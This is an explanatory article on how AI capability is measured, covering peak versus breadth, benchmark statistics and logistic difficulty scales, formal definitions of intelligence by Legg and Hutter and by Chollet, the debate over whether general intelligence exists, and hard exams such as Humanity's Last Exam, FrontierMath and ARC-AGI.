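# Measuring how far the most capable AI systems reach and how broadly they perform

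## Peak ability and breadth of ability as two different measurements

The capability of an AI system is what it can do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions, rather than what it tends to do. People who measure capability usually want to know either its peak, which is how hard a task the system can manage, or its breadth, which is how much of a stated range of tasks it performs to a stated standard. The chess program Stockfish, which beats every human player, has an extreme peak and almost no breadth. A good office administrator can do many kinds of tasks, but usually none at such an extreme level.

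Most of the AI systems that people now argue about are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and, with the right tools, carry out work on a computer. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described their abilities as "jagged" because they did many well-defined tasks in mathematics, coding and science, but a simple error could derail them in a project with many steps. Measures of peak ability and breadth can therefore easily give different results for the same system.

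### From answers to scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, calls a single question or problem a test item and a single attempt at it a trial. The evaluator sends each item to the system, often several times, and grades the responses. A short program can grade multiple-choice items. When many answers could be right, experts write a rubric, a set of explicit criteria for each level of credit, and a person or a second language model applies it. NAAIMES advises checking the machine grader against human judgements on a sample, and warns that automation tempts evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

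AI systems are usually scored by the proportion of their outputs that are correct. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes two quantities that this proportion can represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the specific questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions from which they are sampled. Claims about breadth nearly always concern generalized accuracy. If a system gets 62 of 100 questions right, 62% is an exact record of that run, but as an estimate for the wider population it has a margin of error of about 9.5 percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level. Two systems can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark while the evidence that they differ on the wider population remains weak.

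A score alone also doesn't show how well a system did, since 10% might be a poor result or a remarkable one. Evaluators therefore often collect a human baseline, which is the score or completion time of a described group of people on the same tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on comparing AI systems with human mental abilities, proposes testing a large cross-section of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would get the same tasks, instructions, response format and tools as the system, and the result would be the percentage of them that the system outperforms. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. The choice of comparison group can determine the result. For example,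 a system that writes better French than 95% of a random sample of American adults has mostly beaten people who do not speak French.

Published benchmarks often leave out how well people do on the same test and under what conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test.

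### Two systems with the same average

Suppose two systems each attempt the same five tasks many times. System A succeeds on 95, 95, 90, 20 and 10% of its attempts. System B succeeds on 65, 62, 62, 61 and 60%. Both systems average 62%.

| Summary | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 62% | 62% | neither |
| Best task | 95% | 65% | A |
| Worst task | 10% | 60% | B |
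| Tasks above 80% | 3 | 0 | A |
| Tasks above 50% | 3 | 5 | B |

Which row to use depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether any of the five tasks is nearly solved should look at the best task, while someone who has to rely on the system for all five should look at the worst. The last two rows both measure breadth, but they rank the systems in opposite orders because they set different standards. "Broader" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies a threshold. Morris and colleagues include one in their definition of generality, which is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target threshold.

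Real scores also show that averages can hide differences in how performance varies. NIST looked at two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each. One part has word problems about small tables of data, and the other has arguments to judge as valid or invalid. On the table problems, scores varied more from question to question, but results on any one question were fairly consistent. The models were less consistent on each question about arguments, and scores varied less between those questions.

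The table doesn't show how hard any of the five tasks is, and a success rate of 95% shows a high peak only if the task is hard. A's best results might be in arithmetic and its worst in open research problems, or the other way around. Measuring peak ability therefore requires a scale of difficulty.

### The logistic curve

Several methods of measuring AI get that scale from the same formula:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

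A system's ability and a task's difficulty are numbers on the same scale, and the success rate depends only on the gap between them. When the gap is zero, the success rate is 1/2, so a task's difficulty is the ability at which a system succeeds half the time.

With a slope of 1, a system whose ability is 2 units above the difficulty has a predicted success rate of 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 88%. At 2 units below, the rate is 12%, and at 4 units above, it is 98%. Moving from 0 to 2 units above the difficulty therefore adds 38 percentage points, while moving from 2 to 4 adds only 10. A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so close to the maximum that even large differences in ability barely change their scores, and it can no longer separate them.

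The slope sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability exceeds difficulty by 2 units, a slope of 2 gives a 98% chance of success and a slope of 0.5 gives 73%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) attributes the slope for a whole benchmark to how widely its items vary in difficulty. If the items are nearly equal in difficulty, a system becomes able to solve most of them at about the same ability level, so the curve is steep. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fits such a curve to each benchmark in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It observes that benchmarks with steep curves tend to saturate quickly, while those with shallow curves can distinguish systems over a wider range of ability.

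Researchers can't observe ability or difficulty directly, so they estimate both by finding the values that best fit the scores. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. The size of the unit is also arbitrary. The simple formula runs from 0 to 100%, but scores on real tests may cover a narrower range. On a four-option multiple-choice test, blind guessing earns 25%, so the curve starts there and its midpoint is 62.5%. Errors in the answer key can also keep the top of the curve below 100%.

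This method estimates difficulty for the systems, which may not match what people find hard. NIST used the results of 22 language models to estimate the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. NIST leaves open whether models and people struggle with different things or the labels were poor guides even to human difficulty.

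As long as slopes are positive, the formula predicts that a system with more ability will have a higher success rate on every task. System A beats system B on three tasks and loses on two, and no pair of ability numbers can produce that pattern. A single-ability model will fit the two systems as best it can and treat the change in ranking between tasks as error. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, but they use one for simplicity.

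Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that benchmark scores are highly correlated, even across subjects, so a system that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the rest. Epoch AI leaves open whether this comes from some underlying general ability or from companies working separately on every domain. Either way, the correlation describes how systems compare with one another. Suppose a system is tested on five tasks and scores 95% on one and 10% on another. If every new system gained 5 points on all five tasks, the scores would correlate perfectly, but the gap between those two tasks would hardly close.

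### Three meanings of "frontier"

The word "frontier" turns up throughout this field, and writers use it for at least three different things.

"Frontier" often means the few best existing AI systems. NAAIMES uses the word for models with cutting-edge capabilities, and Ho and colleagues trace a "capabilities frontier" through the models that were the best available when they were released.

Peak ability can also mean the hardest thing that any system has done. Taking the better of system A's and system B's results on each task gives 95, 95, 90, 61 and 60%, an average of about 80%, though neither system has that profile. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) made the same calculation with three models and 615 business questions. Taking the best of the three scores on each question gave 92.8%, 4.5 points above the leading single model. Some of that gap is probably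 luck, since the best of three attempts by one model would also beat its average attempt. Still, the study found that one model often caught what another missed, and that only 6.2% of the individual grading criteria were missed by all three.

The third usage comes from a field experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, published in *Organization Science* in 2026. Their "jagged technological frontier" is the boundary between what a system can and cannot do. Harvard's D3 research institute explains that tasks that look about equally hard to people can lie on opposite sides of it. The consultants used GPT-4, a model from 2023. According to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*, GPT-4 improved a worker's performance by as much as 40% on tasks inside the boundary, while performance on tasks outside it dropped by 19 percentage points on average. Later models have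 surely moved the boundary, so these figures are out of date, but the experiment showed that a capable assistant can make skilled people worse at a task that looks suitable for it.

A boundary with a separate point for each kind of task describes one system's breadth. The term "frontier" is most useful for the highest capability that any existing system has shown, on one task or on a common scale. "Jagged profile" can then describe very uneven performance across tasks that people find about equally hard.

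### Which decisions turn on the peak

Forecasts of when AI will first be able to do something are about peak ability. When Ho and colleagues project future progress, they extrapolate only from models that were the best at release, because the many weaker models released around the same time don't affect what becomes possible first.

AI companies' safety rules also tend to depend on peak ability in specific areas. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of twelve AI companies and found that nine set capability thresholds, levels of a specific ability at which the company must add protections. The most common thresholds cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for instance, if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical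 threat, even if it is weak at other tasks. An average over many subjects would be the wrong measure here, because a dangerous skill could improve a lot without changing the average much.

A measured peak is also a lower bound, because a poor test can miss an ability the system has. Seven of the twelve policies therefore aim to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, and Google DeepMind applies some protections before a model reaches the threshold.

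Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes production as a chain with weak links, so large gains have to wait until machines can take over the vast majority of them. Harm can come sooner, because damaging a single link can be very costly. A system that is superhuman only at software engineering, for example, could help someone attack the financial system. This contrast between breadth and peak ability is slightly oversimplified, since many attacks also require a chain of steps, and Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as the minimal *set* of capabilities that a model would need to cause severe harm. But that set is far smaller than the range of skills in an ordinary job, and a human attacker can supply what the model lacks.

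Whether an AI system can replace a worker depends on its breadth, and above all on the weakest skill that the job requires. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models production as a series of tasks whose qualities multiply, so one bad component can ruin the whole. If a job requires all five tasks from the example to be done correctly, and failures are independent, system A completes the job 1.6% of the time and system B 9.1%. No employer would accept either rate, but B succeeds nearly six times as often as A, even though it isn't impressive on any single task.

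The ranking reverses if a person still does the last two tasks. On the remaining three, A completes all of them 81% of the time and B 25%. In a related result, Gans and Goldfarb find that as machines take over some tasks, workers can put more time into the rest, and their income may even rise. They therefore argue that the common indices of job exposure, which average over tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace when the tasks depend on one another.

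All of this assumes that the person knows which two tasks to keep. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats that knowledge as a separate condition, because a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people cannot tell where it is reliable. Users have little to work out with system B, but if they give system A the wrong task, it fails at least four times in five.

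## What it means to be more intelligent at the top end

Calling system A or system B more intelligent overall requires choosing how much each of the five tasks counts. Choosing those weights gets harder once both systems outperform every person, because there is no longer a human example of what the next step up looks like. The best-known attempt to set the weights for all possible systems dates from 2007.

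### Universal intelligence

An IQ score describes a person relative to a group. Test designers fit the group's results to a bell curve and set the average at 100. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, argue that such a relative scale would be poor for machines, since some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the group would keep changing as technology advanced. They wanted an absolute measure, based on the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

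An agent, in this sense, is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with a new observation and a numerical reward, and the goal is to collect reward. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

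- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a trillion random digits almost certainly have no short program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one millionth.

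There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on it. When the question is which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth.

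This definition takes breadth into account. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would collect a lot of reward in the chess environment, but chess is a single term with a small weight, and Deep Blue would fail nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. Agents that remember more steps or plan further ahead score higher still. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that nobody could ever run exactly, which always takes the action with the highest expected reward across all environments consistent with what it has seen.

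The formula is less useful for comparing two systems that are both very capable. Both would do well in simple environments, so any large differences between them would be in complex ones, where the weights are tiny. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the environments at or below 100 bits. A single environment above 100 bits has a weight of less than 1 in 10^30. One system could therefore be far better than another at a task like original research and have almost the same universal intelligence.

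An environment's complexity also doesn't determine its difficulty, since even an extremely intricate environment could give full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity to reward agents for correctly applying Occam's razor, so their formula doesn't supply the scale of difficulty that a measure of peak ability needs.

### Who chooses the weights

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can compute an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter accept this and offer a definition rather than a test, though they suggest that a test could generate random environments and weight the agent's results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build one in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", which means that a calculation can get closer and closer to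 the true value, but nobody can tell how close it is.

A worse problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in or, in theoretical terms, on the reference machine that runs it. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, and Legg and Hutter expected this to have a minor effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. But the weights are exponential in K, so a shift of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

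Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how much this matters. It describes an environment where the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward ever. If the weights are chosen so that this environment counts for 99.9% of the total, any agent that happens to make the right first move scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001. If AIXI, the supposedly perfect agent, makes the wrong first move, it scores close to the minimum. By a related construction, any policy that a computer can carry out, including "do nothing", can score close to the maximum.

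These choices of machine seem absurd, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring the machine to be easy to describe on a second machine doesn't solve the problem, because the second machine must then be chosen too.

Leike and Hutter also prove that, whatever the weights, no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. For any agent that does better in one environment, there is another environment that penalizes exactly what it does. Any ranking of two agents over all environments therefore depends on the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, which is the formula's only basis for setting the weights.

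This problem is less serious in practice because people who compare AI systems care about only a small part of the space of environments. Nearly all would agree that an environment designed to punish AIXI's first move doesn't matter. But that agreement comes from human purposes, which Legg and Hutter had hoped to leave out.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) deliberately brings human purposes back into the measurement of intelligence. It argues that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can raise a program's skill as far as they like by writing their own knowledge into it or giving it more training data. Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could play only a restricted version, with 16 of the more than 100 characters, and within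 days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found strategies that reliably beat it.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a stated scope of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with) and its experience (how much practice it gets). If two systems have the same priors and the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

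It also has to take account of how far the test differs from the practice. Chollet calls this generalization difficulty and defines it as

H(test solution | training solution) / H(test solution)

H is the length of the shortest program, the same uncomputable quantity as Legg and Hutter's K. The denominator is the length of the shortest program that does well enough on the test. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that can convert the simplest perfect training solution into such a test solution. If the test solution takes 1,000 bits and the conversion takes 200, the generalization difficulty is 0.2. It is zero if the training solution already works on the test.

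In an example from Chollet, a system receives two labelled points on a line, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). The simplest rule that fits them is that positive numbers are "true" and negative numbers are "false". This rule gets the test point wrong, because −0.1 is labelled "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. The simplest account of past experience is therefore not always the best preparation for something new, which counts somewhat against Occam's razor.

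These definitions can reverse a ranking. Suppose two systems with the same priors learn a new game. One reaches a 90% success rate after 10 hours of practice, and the other reaches 95% after 10,000 hours. The second is the better player, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Legg and Hutter would also give some credit for fast learning, since an agent that learns slowly misses out on early reward, but none for using less computing power. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just for having a smaller brain.

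Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, deny that slow learning means less intelligence. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a level is as good as one who took one year. The philosophy news site Daily Nous discussed the commentary in a post titled *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and one philosopher objected in the comments that the gap between infants and language models is too large to dismiss this way. She argued that an infant learns a language from so few examples that it must be recognising patterns, while a model relies on the sheer volume of its data.

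The chess comparison seems right about chess, where the task is fixed and the masters have already learned it. We can learn little from it about how the two masters would do at a game they had never seen. That matters at the top end, because an unsolved problem doesn't come with thousands of solved examples to practise on.

However, learning efficiency is hard to measure in the systems people most want to rank. The largest models were trained on enormous amounts of data, much of it undisclosed, so outsiders can't easily tell what a model knew before a test or how much it had practiced similar tasks. The ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of Chollet's paper, try to limit this problem by using unfamiliar puzzles that need very little prior knowledge.

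In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also want to measure how fast a system learns new tasks, but they disagree with Chollet about using human intelligence as the reference point. Chollet thinks this is necessary because human-relevant tasks are the only scope that anyone can meaningfully assess at present. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that anchoring tests to human performance limits them to human tasks, and that useful abilities may lie elsewhere. They restrict their definition to tasks that have "utility" but leave that term open, so anyone averaging learning speed over many tasks will still have to decide which ones matter most.

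### After a system beats everyone

If a system outscores all 1,000 people who took a test, a much better system would get the same percentile. A larger or more expert group would help only until a system beat the group's best member. "Superhuman" is the top level in the Levels of AGI scheme because there is no one left to compare with.

Large differences in ability can be hidden above that point, as in chess. Goldfeder and colleagues say it isn't very hard to write a program that plays far better than Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever. Chess programs still differ greatly in strength, and their developers rank them by having them play each other. The usual rating system, Elo, uses essentially the logistic curve from the last section, with an opponent's rating in place of a task's difficulty. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of about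 91%.

Direct competition works for chess because being good at chess is more or less the same as winning. Most tasks have no opponent, so "better" can mean faster, cheaper, more reliable, or able to do harder tasks or more kinds of task. Here are three imaginary systems that all beat the best human engineer on every row.

| | System C | System D | System E | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine problems solved | 97% | 99.9% | 95% | 90% |
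| Very hard problems solved | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Cost per attempt | $100 | $100 | $1 | $1,000 |

C can do the hardest problems, D is the most reliable and E is the cheapest. If a project needs 100 routine problems solved without a mistake, and mistakes are independent, D will succeed 90% of the time, C about 5% and E less than 1%. If mistakes are easy to spot and the problem can be tried again, E is the obvious choice, because a correct routine answer costs about $1.05 from E and at least $100 from either of the others.

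Even C's lead on very hard problems depends on how the comparison is set up. For the price of one attempt by C, E can make 100. If each of E's attempts has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one will succeed 63% of the time, compared with 20% for C's single attempt. The extra attempts only help if someone can tell which answer is right. The 63% is also optimistic, because attempts by one system tend to fail in similar ways.

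This table doesn't show which system is most intelligent under either definition. Legg and Hutter's definition ignores cost, and whether it ranks C or D higher depends on the complexity of the problems. Applying Chollet's definition would require knowing how much each system had practised. A person with a particular project can easily choose a system, but that choice won't apply to someone with a different project.

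### Ranking scales and interval scales

People who agree on which system is better may still want to know by how much. A ranking scale gives only the order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, every unit is the same size, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. A scale also needs a true zero before we can say that one amount is twice another. Twenty degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as ten, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water.

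A sceptical argument from 2026 is that there is "no good y-axis" for AI capability, meaning no interval scale for the vertical axis of a progress graph. Claims that progress is speeding up, slowing down or stalling need such a scale because they compare the sizes of gains. Every available measure takes its units from something other than capability itself.

- On a benchmark, one unit is one more correct answer, and the last few questions may take far more ability than the first few.
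- On a scale fitted with the logistic curve, the unit depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Other shapes can fit the same scores about equally well, and they stretch some gaps and shrink others.
- Measures based on how long a task takes a person do have real units. But the time people need may grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, in which case steady gains in ability would look like repeated doublings.

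There is also an underlying gap between what a test measures and what people want to know. Even a perfect interval scale for answering mathematics questions wouldn't show how much closer a given gain in score brings a system to being a good mathematician.

Treating any one of these measures as capability itself can lead to strange conclusions. When a quantity doubles, it grows by as much as it had in its entire history. If capability were proportional to a measure that doubled between two versions of a model, that upgrade would be as big an advance as all the progress from the first computers to the earlier version.

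A good way to test the argument is to change the scale and see which claims still hold. Suppose three successive systems score 1, 2 and 4 on some measure. The other two rows below are calculated from those scores, and all three put the systems in the same order.

| Scale | First system | Second system | Third system | Second gain compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1 | 2 | 4 | twice as large |
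| Logarithm (base 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | the same |
| 1 − 1/score | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | half as large |

The third system beats the second on every row, but progress doubled only on the first. On the other two, it held steady or slowed by half. Without a reason to prefer one scale, there is no fact about which of these happened.

Even the order of two systems can depend on the scale when scores are averaged. If one system scores 1 and 9 on two tasks and another scores 4 and 5, the first has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. Taking the square root of every score keeps the order on each task, but the averages become 2 and about 2.1, so the second system is ahead. A claim that one system is better on average therefore depends on the scale used for each task as well as on the tasks' weights.

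Some claims about progress don't depend on which scale is used to measure capability. If one company's best model reached a certain level in March and a rival's reached it in September, the rival was six months behind on any scale, because the gap is in calendar time. A sudden upward bend in a trend also remains under any smooth change of scale, although its size can change. That gives some support to claims of faster progress based on an index, as long as the index didn't start using different tests at the same time. Claims that a system halved the cost of a stated task, or solved a problem no one else had solved, don't require a capability scale.

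The sceptical argument is therefore right about most statements of the form "AI became twice as capable", but it doesn't make progress unknowable. Early thermometers had a similar defect, since different liquids expand at different rates and so the size of a degree depended on the liquid used. Physicists eventually got a principled scale from thermodynamics, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of capability.

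### Whether general intelligence exists

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human abilities are highly specialised and that their apparent generality is an illusion. People are terrible at chess, for example, because they don't have the memory to search through enough possible moves.

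Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He regards brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, the idealised computers that can run any program. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

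LeCun, Goldfeder and colleagues replied in February 2026 with their paper on specialisation. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but argue that even if they were, limited memory, time and attention would still restrict people to a tiny sliver of all possible problems. They write that "we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots."

Chollet had described some of those blind spots in 2019. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They can solve packing puzzles in two dimensions, struggle in three and are effectively helpless in four. But he also compared the mind to the body, which evolved for running on the savanna and can still climb Everest and swim across lakes. In his view both are general only in a limited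 sense, and generality is a matter of degree.

Both sides also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Goldfeder and colleagues take it to rule out true generality. However, that average gives every problem equal weight, and Chollet notes that the problems that come up in our universe are nothing like an equal sample. Any weighting that favours some problems, such as Legg and Hutter's, allows one method to be better overall. So the theorem rules out a system that is best at everything, but one system could still be better than another at nearly everything people will ask of it.

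The psychologist Alison Gopnik reached LeCun's conclusion with a different argument. She told Scientific American, in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but for related reasons they are bad at long-term planning.

*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, defends the concept but admits that its defenders have no formal definition. It argues that human ancestors never dealt with skyscrapers or moon rockets, so evolution can't have given people the specific skills to build them, yet people acquired those skills. Chen and colleagues treat humans as the standard example of general intelligence. They call the view that general intelligence doesn't exist coherent, but set it aside as too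 disconnected from most discussion of AI.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "general". Hassabis accepts that people are specialised to some degree, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can learn an impressive range of things. They differ on whether that range is wide enough to call general, which depends on whether it is compared with what other animals can learn or with every possible problem.

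Hassabis's version of generality is poorly suited to ranking very capable systems. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s could run any program that a modern data centre can, so the two are equally general in principle. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran similarly argued in the Daily Nous discussion that a universal Turing machine can imitate any other machine but is usually much slower, so if intelligent behaviour has to be timely, the imitation may be much less intelligent than the original. Systems that are all general in Hassabis's sense can therefore be ranked only by what they achieve with limited time, memory and data, which are the limits that LeCun's side emphasises.

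## Hard exams with known answers and how they stop measuring

The usual way to measure peak ability is to write an exam so hard that the best AI systems fail most of it, then track the scores as they rise. Marking is quick and cheap because the examiners already know the answers. But an exam becomes less useful as scores approach the maximum. MMLU, a multiple-choice test in subjects from genetics to international law, came out in 2020, when the language model GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, and that AI companies have since stopped publishing their MMLU results.

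### Making a hard exam

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known attempt to replace MMLU. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI released it in early 2025. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, encouraged by a $500,000 prize pool. Each wrote a question with a short, checkable answer and an explanation. The submission site tested each question on several of the leading models of the time and rejected it if they could answer it. Roughly 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees then checked and revised the questions. The organisers published 2,500 and kept a further set private.

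According to Lee, the best model scored 13.4% when the exam came out, and Google's Gemini 3.1 led with 44.7% in April 2026. Newer models certainly score higher. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a version called HLE-Diamond. The exam has no useful human baseline, because it covers more than a hundred subjects and nobody is an expert in more than a few of them.

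FrontierMath, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, covers only mathematics. Research mathematicians wrote new, unpublished problems that can take a specialist hours or days. Each answer is a number or another mathematical object that a program can check, and the writers chose answers that are very hard to guess. Other mathematicians reviewed the problems, and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them private. At launch, the leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 40.3% on the three original tiers and 14.6% on a harder fourth tier. Those scores are a year old, and the models that have since proved famous open problems would surely do much better.

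Epoch AI also collected a human baseline for FrontierMath in 2025. Eight teams of mathematicians and strong students had four and a half hours and internet access to work on a sample of the questions. The average team solved about 19% of the sample, and the teams together solved about 35%. These figures depend heavily on the time limit, since many of the problems were meant to take longer.

### The ARC-AGI tests

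Most people couldn't answer a typical question in either of those exams, but Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use tasks that ordinary people can do. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the tests' yearly competition, describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025, the designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

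Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the winning competition entry solved 91.25% of the hidden puzzles in 2026, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Entries have to run on limited hardware without internet access, so they can't call the largest commercial models. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an entry that compressed an open model to fit on four graphics cards and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

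ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games on a 64×64 grid. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. *Schema* (2026), a paper about a system for playing these games, lists 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games on which the organisers test models themselves, and 55 private games for the competition.

The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by only the people who completed it. If a system takes more actions than the baseline, its credit falls with the square of the ratio, so it gets a quarter of the credit for taking twice as many actions and 1% for taking ten times as many. Later levels count for more. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, a system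 beats the test if it matches human efficiency on average across private games it has never seen.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1% in May. At the end of July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) noted that no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one of the games. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test setup, which is the same for every company's models. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November, though it scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record on the standard setup, with a score of 79% according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), or 81.2% according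 to Faisal, who takes the figure from the competition organisers' December results.

Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that models would solve games but still waste many more actions than people. Scores may have risen so abruptly partly because a model that almost understands a game gets nearly no credit.

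The organisers don't regard the result as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. They plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### How much one question reveals

The logistic curve makes it possible to calculate how fast an exam loses its value as scores rise. Suppose a system has a probability p of answering a question correctly. With a slope of 1, the information that its answer gives about its ability is

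information = p × (1 − p)

This formula compares how much the success rate changes with ability to how much chance affects a single answer. With a slope of 1, a small rise in ability raises the success rate by p(1 − p) times that amount. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is also p(1 − p). Information is the square of the rate of change divided by the variance, which leaves p(1 − p). For any other slope, the result is multiplied by the slope squared.

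| Success rate | Information per question | Standard error of ability after 100 questions | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 units | 100 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 units | 278 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1.01 units | 2,525 |

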